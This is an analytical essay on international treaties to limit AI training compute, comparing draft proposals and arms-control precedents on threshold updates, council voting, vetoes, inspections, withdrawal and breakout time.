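| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to fall a hundredfold | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
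| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 9-fold | 2.1 years | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40-fold | 1.2 years | 6.4 × 10²⁸ |

If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a legal training run would match one beyond the early-2026 frontier before members held their first review. Even at threefold a year, MIRI's ceiling would allow models in about six years as capable as those a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP allows now. The starting limit therefore matters less than it first appears, unless the treaty can also slow algorithmic progress or keep lowering the limit.

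The MIRI team assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a central estimate of 6. It measures how much capability rises with compute among models built to the same recipe, then attributes any improvement that extra compute can't explain to better algorithms. The result depends heavily on which family of models is used for the first step. Across three families, the yearly factor ranged from 1, which means no progress, to 50. For frontier models, the central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

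The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed important innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others taken from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. For small models, the total gain over the eleven years was therefore less than a hundredfold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year at most.

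Efficiency gains were much larger at larger scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore have come from companies using more computation each year.

If so, a treaty's limits would become outdated more slowly. Small hidden clusters would gain less from new algorithms than the leading companies did, and a cap on computation would prevent some of those gains. But treaty drafters should be careful about relying on this. The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, whereas a model trained with 10²² FLOP typically has billions. The unmonitored range in the MIRI draft thus includes models much larger than those Gundlach and colleagues tested. Their experiments also covered only pre-training.

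None of these estimates covers the second half of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI progress sped up drastically because AI systems were helping to build their successors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could make algorithms improve faster than they already do.

Cheaper chips add to the problem. The same paper estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 in 2030. More people could then afford a cluster large enough to need monitoring, even if the legal definition stayed the same.

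### Gains that a training limit misses

Some improvements need little or no training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that better post-training adds a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in pre-training, that would make a ninefold gain each year and bring today's frontier within MIRI's ceiling in about two years. The ninefold estimate for frontier models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* may already include part of the post-training gain, because it measures what finished models can do. Multiplying that estimate by the post-training gain would risk counting the same progress twice.

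MIRI's separate ceiling for post-training helps, but it applies to each run. The draft has no rule for adding up runs on the same model, so a developer could propose ten runs of just under 10²³ FLOP each and improve one model with nearly ten times the ceiling. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, since each would need their approval, but a limit on each model's total post-training compute would be safer because it wouldn't depend on inspectors recognising the pattern.

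A developer can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such methods further improve a trained model's capabilities. Training limits do not count this computation. The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms for inference, but its list of approved techniques applies only to methods that change a model's weights. Somebody could still find a new way of prompting that made an old model much more capable. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for this.

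Barnett notes that a model that is dangerous only with a great deal of inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. They would then have to check what the model was doing as well as whether anyone was training it. Aguirre's speed limit on inference would restrict such use more directly, but it too would weaken as models needed less compute to run.

Scholefield and colleagues review measures other than computation that drafters have considered. One is the number of weights in a model, which tends to rise with training compute but is harder to monitor. Another is the quality of training data, which has no standard measure. The campaign group PauseAI would also cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but admits that such capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

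Compute therefore remains the most practical basis for an initial limit, as long as the limit can be corrected later using test results. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could test models trained within the legal limits and revise those limits based on the results. The tests would reveal progress among developers who follow the rules, but a secret project might have better algorithms than those used to train the tested models.

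### Rules for changing the limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have a future agency adjust its ceiling, but its article on the yearly review contains no voting rule. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in two months, which is much easier to keep up with than a sixfold change between yearly reviews.

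The two later draft treaties are more specific. The table compares them with two treaties already in force.

| Agreement | Technical changes, including numerical limits | Changes to the main text |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The technical body decides, and any council member can veto; urgent changes last 30 days without council approval | Consensus of the council |
| Book draft treaty | Majority of the council | Acceptance by every member, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends the change |
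| Chemical Weapons Convention | No objection within 90 days of a council recommendation; otherwise members decide together | No votes against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour |
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus if possible, otherwise a qualified majority; binds every member | Ratification; binds only members that ratify |

Under the MIRI draft, the director-general of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size limit for unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research when delay would pose a security risk. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

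For training limits, this is about as fast as any treaty could be. If tests showed that models trained with 10²³ FLOP had become dangerous, the director-general could lower the ceiling the same day. But if the United States or China withheld its approval, the ceiling would return to 10²⁴ after a month. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in about 1.2 days at 8-bit precision, so a developer that could get its run approved or hide it would need only a brief lapse to finish.

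The emergency power is less useful for changing the cluster limit. The draft gives members 120 days to find and move the clusters covered at the start. If the director-general used the power to lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, the change could lapse before members had found the smaller clusters.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does stop anyone from raising the ceiling unless both powers agree. But a fixed ceiling becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so a government that wants looser rules only has to refuse to lower it.

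The book's draft treaty lets a majority of its council approve technical changes. For an amendment to the main text, a third of the members must support considering it, and every member must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, members that don't respond within 90 days count as having accepted it, but a single rejection still blocks it.

### What the older treaties suggest

The book draft's 90-day rule resembles Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention but goes further. The convention treats members' silence as approval only for administrative or technical changes to its annexes, such as additions to the lists of controlled chemicals. The core rules on challenge inspections cannot be changed this way, even though they are in an annex.

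If a member objects to a technical change, the matter goes to a conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. This protects members' right to object without giving each of them a permanent veto, and it would suit AI thresholds better than the veto that the MIRI draft gives each council member.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment timetable would be too slow for compute thresholds. The director-general has up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the council has 90 to make a recommendation, and members have 90 to object. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. That adds up to about 14 months even if nobody objects. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computation needed for a dangerous model could fall nearly eightfold in that time. When members added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's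 lists, the first such additions, the process took about 20 months, from October 2018 to June 2020.

The Montreal Protocol is a better model for tightening limits repeatedly. Its members try to agree on adjustments to existing limits by consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds even the members that voted against it.

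Members of the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment procedure in 1990 to turn a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting gases into a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Scientific and technical panels report to them regularly, so they don't have to rely on one government's account of the evidence. An AI treaty could have a similar panel estimate algorithmic progress, though some of its evidence would have to stay secret.

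But the shortcut works only for chemicals already on the list. Members had to amend the protocol to control hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that was not on it. They agreed on the amendment in 2016, and it took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. An AI treaty that limited only training might face the same delay if it later needed to limit inference. It could avoid this by covering both from the start and setting the inference limit high until there was reason to lower it.

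Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol also take time. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, and the change normally takes effect six months after formal notice. The procedure could work for a yearly reduction in a compute ceiling, but it would also need an emergency power like MIRI's.

Shipping uses another form of tacit acceptance. Under an older version of the main treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of members had to accept an amendment, and several sets of amendments never took effect because too few countries got round to accepting them. Since the 1974 version, a technical amendment takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of members, or from members that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Countries that object can opt out of the amendment, but an AI treaty couldn't safely allow this, because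 a company could then move its training to a country that had kept the old limit.

### Speed and consent

Governments have good reason to want a say in these changes. A country might join a treaty whose ceiling affects only a few AI companies and later find that it also covers university and hospital laboratories. A limit of 10²² FLOP would apply to work that 16 H100s can do in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous officials could impose restrictions with little or no benefit. Yet under their proposal, members outside the council could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

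National law may also prevent an international body from changing the rules quickly. In 2006, a US appeals court held that a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was not law that American courts could enforce, partly because such a delegation of power would raise serious constitutional questions. The case did not concern the protocol's adjustment procedure, but an American government joining an AI treaty would still be wise to have Congress authorise regulators in advance to put new limits into effect.

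A treaty could combine speed and consent by making reductions in the compute ceiling automatic. For example, the ceiling could fall by a factor of three each year unless the council agreed to hold it steady. Members would consent to this schedule when they ratified the treaty, and a single government could no longer block a reduction by refusing to vote. If tests showed little progress in algorithms, the council could skip a reduction. The director-general would still need the 30-day power to respond to sudden advances. Changes to the treaty's purpose or governing bodies could require much broader consent.

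The main risk is that the schedule would be wrong. If algorithms improved more slowly than expected and one council member refused to hold the limit steady, the treaty would restrict harmless work. Letting a panel of experts suspend a reduction for a year would lower that risk, but governments would have to trust the panel.

An automatic schedule would also reach its practical limit fairly soon. If the ceiling fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. To keep secret training difficult, the limit on cluster size would have to fall too, until it covered clusters that are very hard to detect. After that, the treaty would depend mostly on its restrictions on research.

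## Who votes and who can veto

An automatic schedule for lowering the ceiling would take one decision away from governments, but somebody would still have to approve inspections, allow or refuse sales of chipmaking equipment, and choose the officials who run the system. Existing proposals would give these decisions to two governments, a council of 15 or more, or whoever has paid for the largest share.

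### Who sits on the council

Under the MIRI draft agreement, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China as members. Decisions the council makes on its own initiative require consensus, so either country can block them. Each can also veto decisions by the technical body. The council may invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote. It can also admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect it to consider states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development".

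The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and a conference of all member states elects the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Each council member has one vote and no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the director-general needs two-thirds.

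Scher and colleagues' council has little in common with the IAEA's board, although they write that it "emulates" the board. The IAEA's board has 35 members. The outgoing board normally designates 13 of them, mostly countries that lead in nuclear technology or in producing materials such as uranium, and the agency's members elect the other 22. Most decisions need only a majority of those voting. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia voting against. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes an AI agency modelled on the IAEA and built up from the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

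Votes can also depend on money or use. In 1964 the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat to own and run a global system of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its voting rules in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each country's vote reflected its expected share of long-distance telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

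On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. But for budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it if the other three allies voted with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

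MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Governments would jointly fund a project to build AGI, and members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. The eight other founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23% in stages, though companies that bought shares would get no vote.

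Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes for their role in the chip supply chain, could do so together. But the treaty text in his appendix leaves out the requirement for founders' consent. Without it, the others could outvote those four, which would hold about 7% of the votes if the smaller founders had equal shares.

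None of these designs gives countries votes according to how much compute they have. Under such a rule, the United States could outvote everyone else because its companies own most of the world's AI compute. China would then have little reason to join. Countries could also gain votes by building data centres, which would undermine a treaty meant to limit them.

### What each veto covers

In the MIRI draft, the effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two powers disagree.

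| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, in any member country | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing | The run cannot start |
| Sale of chipmaking equipment within or between member countries | The council | The sale does not go ahead |
| Exemptions, for example for medicine | The technical body, subject to either power's veto | The normal limits apply |
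| Change to a training limit or other technical rule | The technical body, subject to either power's veto | The old rule stays, or returns after 30 days |
| Annual cap on chip production | The council | There is no cap |
| Challenge inspection | The council | Inspectors stay out |

The draft requires both powers' consent to allow a training run, sell equipment, carry out an inspection or lower the training limit. The argument for this rule is much stronger for training runs and equipment sales, because refusing them stops something that might be dangerous. A stubborn government could use those vetoes to make the agreement stricter than its members intended, which would have drawbacks but would not be unsafe. Refusing an inspection or a lower training limit lets possibly dangerous activity continue.

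Each government could also use its veto as leverage. China could refuse to approve American companies' mid-sized training runs until the United States stopped asking about a suspicious building, and the United States could do the same to Chinese companies. Other countries would have no vote in such a dispute, even if it delayed their own projects.

Article III doesn't make clear which of the technical body's actions can be vetoed. One paragraph lets the council veto the body's "recommendations", while another gives each council member a veto over its "decisions". If the veto covers all decisions, China could cancel an order to pause training or switch off chips at a Chinese data centre, and the United States could do the same for an American one. A final text should bar council members from vetoing orders about their own facilities.

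### When the United States suspects a Chinese site

Suppose American analysts believe that a building in western China holds 5,000 undeclared H100s. The building would use roughly five megawatts, little enough that satellite images might not show whether the chips are there.

Under the MIRI draft, if the United States suspected China of a violation, it would first ask China for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could ask the council for a challenge inspection. Nothing in the draft stops the suspected country from voting, so China could block the inspection. If China agreed to it, China would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

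Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member council votes to block it within 12 hours. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and they must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both were on the council, 39 members could vote, and the inspection would go ahead if at least nine of them declined to block it.

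| Agreement | Votes that decide | Could China block an inspection alone? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Both council members must approve | Yes |
| Book draft treaty | 8 of 15 must approve | No |
| Comprehensive test ban (not in force) | 30 of 51 must approve | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 must vote to stop it | No, and it could not vote |

Under the book's draft treaty, the United States would need a majority. Even with British and French support, it would need the votes of five of the ten elected members, and any abstention would in effect help China.

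China has already accepted rules under which it can't block an inspection alone. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 but has not ratified it. In the final weeks of the test-ban talks, China pressed negotiators to make inspections harder to approve, and they raised the requirement from a simple majority to 30 votes. A data centre may be more sensitive than a test site, but these precedents suggest that Beijing might accept less than a veto.

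Members have never seriously tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, because none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, may reveal how it learned about the site, and can expect a similar demand in return. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the convention's experts to come and confirm what the poison was, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia.

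The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a gentler procedure, which lets a government ask the council to clarify a suspicious situation. If the government's doubts remain after 60 days, or sooner if they are urgent, it can request a special session of all the members. An AI treaty would need a much shorter deadline, because 5,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under five days.

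A vote for inspection doesn't guarantee access either. In February 1993 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to let inspectors into two sites where the agency suspected the country had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under both the MIRI draft and the book draft treaty, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. China could therefore lose the vote in a 15-member council and still obstruct the inspection by objecting to the team. The drafts call for lists of approved inspectors but don't forbid a government to reject someone on the list once an inspection begins. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by letting members object to an inspector only before they receive notice of an inspection.

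### What independent verification adds

Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto on inspections by having the United States and China each check compliance independently. The technical body must give both governments all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. Neither government may interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them, and members must offer asylum to whistleblowers. American intelligence agencies could therefore keep investigating a building after China had refused an inspection. The refusal would be a reason for suspicion, though a government might also refuse an inspection in order to protect an unrelated military secret.

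The United States used its own intelligence, gathered without Soviet consent, in a similar way during the Cold War. In 1983 its satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow. Washington raised the matter in a joint commission that, like the MIRI council, could act only if both sides agreed. The commission could not settle the dispute, and Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it in 1989.

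Satellites can spot a radar the size of a large building much more easily than 5,000 chips. The MIRI paper describes challenge inspections as critical because, without a credible threat of detection, governments may fear that their rivals are cheating.

Independent verification also gives the other members little help, because the draft entitles only the United States and China to all of the technical body's information. If the two disagreed about a site, Japan or India might have to decide which of them to believe. Many governments remember the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and would want to see the evidence.

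The veto has a practical defence. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreigners into a secret military site just because other countries voted for it. A treaty that gave both countries a veto might at least get them to sign.

But the two powers could agree on some inspections in advance. The 1987 missile treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, without anyone's permission. The MIRI draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 per country per year. It could let each power order five of these without the council's approval and require approval for the rest. This would go further than the missile treaty, which allowed inspections only at sites on an agreed list, but a limit of five would reduce the risk that inspections became a cover for spying.

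### The countries that supply the chips

The MIRI draft relies heavily on countries that have no vote. Inspectors would have to work in Taiwan's chip plants and South Korea's memory plants, and track the machines that the Netherlands and Japan make for those plants. If one of these governments did not join, inspectors would be unable to monitor part of the supply chain.

These countries would also give up control over some of their most valuable exports. Under the draft, ASML could not sell a lithography machine to Samsung's plants in South Korea unless both the United States and China approved. A Japanese company would need the same approval to sell AI chipmaking equipment to a factory in Japan. China, which now objects to American controls on what ASML may sell to it, could block ASML's sales to every other country.

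Forethought's 2026 proposal describes how the supplier countries could in principle demand a say by threatening to withhold chips or lithography machines from the United States, or to supply China instead. MacAskill concedes that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments might act differently if they believed AGI was close. He suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. European governments similarly negotiated as a bloc in the Intelsat talks.

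The United States also has leverage over the supplier countries. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, American companies buy most of the best chips, and Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the suppliers' bargaining power could fall if the United States developed its own chip industry or owned enough chips. The supplier countries would therefore do best to ask for a vote while a treaty is being negotiated.

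Adding them to the MIRI council would create a new problem, because every council member gets a veto. Suppose each member would approve a justified inspection nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that all of them approve is:

2 members: 0.9² = 81%

6 members: 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

These figures are only illustrative because real governments influence one another, but a larger council would work much better under majority voting. The IAEA can designate leading uranium producers as members of its board, and an AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the leading producers of chips and chipmaking machines. The book draft treaty doesn't do this. It would give Russia and France permanent seats, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to win elections.

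### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as a province and objects to its membership in bodies made up of states. The IAEA has nevertheless continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites since the island lost its place in the UN and the agency in 1971. Scher and colleagues would therefore copy this arrangement for AI, with Taiwan accepting both routine and challenge inspections.

An AI version of Taiwan's nuclear inspection arrangement would give inspectors access without forcing China to recognise Taiwan as a state. But the nuclear arrangement covers a few reactors on an island with no nuclear weapons, whereas the AI version would govern an industry that the whole world depends on. Taiwan would also have to meet all the duties of membership without any say in the rules.

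If Taiwan did not count as a member, the draft's trade restrictions on non-members could cut TSMC off from new machines. The proposed arrangement doesn't address this problem.

If the arrangement treated Taiwan as a member for trade, every sale of chipmaking equipment to TSMC would need China's consent. China could withhold it and let Taiwan's most important industry fall behind. The United States could retaliate by blocking machines for Chinese factories, but Taiwan would have to rely on it to do so. A safer arrangement would automatically approve replacement machines for any factory that inspectors were already monitoring.

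A better precedent for Taiwan may be the World Trade Organization, which it joined in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China. Taiwan is a full member there without claiming to be a state. MacAskill's proposal goes partway towards this by letting Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei" and buy shares, which carry votes. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

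### Countries without chips

Most countries have few AI chips and no frontier developers. Under the MIRI draft, they would still have to declare any large clusters, police research and accept limits on training. The United States and China could change these countries' obligations without their consent by amending the agreement. These countries would not have to pay for the system, because the council members fund the regular budget. They could also request inspections and attend a review conference every three years. But a country that expects to need AI for its development may care more about having a vote than about not having to pay.

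Developing countries raised this objection in the 1960s and 1970s, when they campaigned against weighted voting, according to *lit review of some international organisations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The founders of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had given richer countries more votes. AI diplomacy has left out many of the same countries. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading AI-governance initiatives outside the UN.

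MacAskill acknowledges that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision. Forethought argues in its introduction to the series that other countries can gain most of the benefits of an international project by having real influence over only a few decisions.

China's public position supports broader membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI, and for developing countries to have a greater voice. In 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told President Obama that China disagreed with the idea of a "group of two". A council on which only China and the United States voted would be hard to reconcile with those statements, and other developing countries could accuse Beijing of abandoning them.

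Beijing may be more flexible in practice. It has accepted bilateral talks with Washington on AI, and it has never offered to give up its UN Security Council veto. It might prefer a body that every country could join but that could not overrule China. The MIRI draft comes close, since membership is meant to be worldwide but only two powers would have vetoes.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that enforce agreed rules on their own use, which could one day let smaller states trust powerful ones to keep their promises. A country that could rely on these chips would depend less on winning votes, but without a vote it would have no say in writing or updating the rules. According to the paper, states able to make chips could also gradually return to producing ones without the guarantees.

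### Whether small councils are faster

Defenders of a small council can reply that AI develops too quickly for 190 governments to debate each decision. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most responsive if few parties have to agree to changes. The founders of Intelsat signed an agreement only two years after the American law that authorised Intelsat. The US government kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and expected developing countries to demand equal votes.

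The Intelsat case is good evidence that a small group can set up an organisation quickly, but weaker evidence that a small council will settle later disputes quickly, especially when its two members are rivals. The two-member Krasnoyarsk commission took six years. By contrast, the 41-member chemical weapons council has 12 hours to stop an inspection before it goes ahead. The book draft treaty allows 24 hours to seek consensus on an urgent change to technical limits, then requires a vote. Deadlines and majority voting can therefore speed up decisions more than keeping the council small.

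A treaty with many members can also share power through a small committee, so that the full membership doesn't have to vote on every question. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol has a 14-member committee, with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. An AI council could divide its seats among the two leading powers, the chip suppliers and other countries elected by region. It could keep the rule that both powers must approve large training runs, since refusing a run is the safer outcome, but let inspections go ahead unless a large majority objected.

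The United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over inspections, and they may value those vetoes more than any other part of the agreement. Each might be more willing to give up its veto if it believed that the other was the more likely of the two to cheat.

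## Withdrawal, violation and enforcement

A government that keeps losing votes, or that wants a more powerful model than the limits allow, can leave the treaty or break it. Leaving is legal, so the treaty has to prevent a former member from starting forbidden training in its own data centres the day after it leaves.

### What the exit clauses require

The MIRI draft and the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have nearly identical exit clauses. As under START, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and nobody else has to accept its reasons. It must give 12 months' notice.

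In the year before it leaves, a withdrawing country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run prohibited systems. It must send all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chipmaking equipment to an approved place abroad, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may use force to stop it. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for requiring a country to disarm before it leaves.

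Older treaties require less notice of withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention require three months, and the main US–Soviet arms treaties required six. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an AI agreement. His reasons are that members might need to leave quickly to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquired enough chips to train at the limit, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

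A long notice period for withdrawal protects the members that stay, but members that fear a non-member are safer with a short one. The treaty could address that fear without anyone leaving by letting members agree to raise or suspend the limits.

Omitting the exit clause would not reliably keep members in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can still leave if the parties intended to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In narrow cases, it can also cite a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. That argument would be weaker if the treaty mentioned the risk.

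### How countries have left

In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. An agreement the next year froze North Korea's plutonium production until 2002, so in that case the notice period gave diplomats time to make progress.

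North Korea began its second attempt to withdraw in December 2002, when it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its main nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but the last day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it return to the treaty, but it has not done so. According to Finke, the UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

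The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement with Moscow on missile defences. It began building silos for missile interceptors in Alaska in June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. The notice period gave Russia warning but no means of stopping the project.

From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 missile treaty. In February 2019, it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations in response to the alleged violation. It tested a missile of a previously banned range 16 days after the treaty ended.

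International law allows a country to suspend its obligations under a treaty after another party commits a serious breach. Suspension would be more dangerous under an AI treaty, because a data centre could begin forbidden training within hours. Drafters should therefore require chips to stay under inspectors' control even while a country has suspended its other obligations.

### How long a breakout would take

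Suppose a country keeps a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and runs it at 40% of its peak speed:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

10²⁴ ÷ (4.0 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours

10²⁶ ÷ (4.0 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The cluster would exceed MIRI's ceiling in an afternoon and match the largest training runs of early 2026 in a month. In 12 months it could pass 10²⁷ FLOP. Notice of withdrawal therefore gives other states time to respond only if inspectors control the chips, physically or through hardware locks, until the chips are gone or disabled.

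Besides chips, a withdrawing country would need data, working code and experienced engineers, and it may have lost some of its expertise after years of restricted research. But it could collect data and plan the training run before giving notice, so the other members could not count on much extra time.

Breakout time also shrinks as computing capacity grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates this with a model in which compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. A country initially has 12 months to respond to a rival's secret breakout, but after two years it has only 5.7 months. Under the model's assumptions about costs and benefits, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause the paper examines.

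### Ways to lengthen it

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By American estimates, the deal lengthened it from two or three months to about a year. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage rather than destroying them. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again, and in 2023 an American official estimated breakout time at about 12 days.

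A cap on chip production would slow the growth in the stock of chips, and with it the shortening of breakout time. The cap would also reduce chipmakers' sales and leave fewer chips for permitted uses such as medical research. It would not affect existing chips, which would remain a threat until they wore out.

Consolidating chips in a few declared sites makes them easier to watch and disable. The book's draft treaty suggests inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the compute ceiling before they arrived, so inspectors would need to live at the largest sites or be able to shut them down remotely.

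Consolidation can also help a government that breaks the treaty, because its chips are already gathered and connected when it expels the inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. This would do much more to protect the treaty, but the owner would have to trust the host with some of its most valuable equipment, and the host might become a target.

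Another approach is to build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their authorisation. To enforce the MIRI draft's ceiling, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need a new licence at least every seven hours, since a one-week licence would allow about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, monthly renewal would be enough.

Alternatively, the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. Either system would require new or modified hardware that is not ready. It would also let a government threaten a rival's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute, and anyone who stole the keys might do the same. A country that left the treaty would still have the chips and could try to break the locks.

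Removing or destroying chips lengthens breakout time the most. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost more than $3 billion. Five American companies owned roughly 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would cost about $450 billion at that price, though newer chips offer more computing for the money. Losing existing AI services would add to the cost. South Korea would also have to give up its advanced chip plants if it withdrew.

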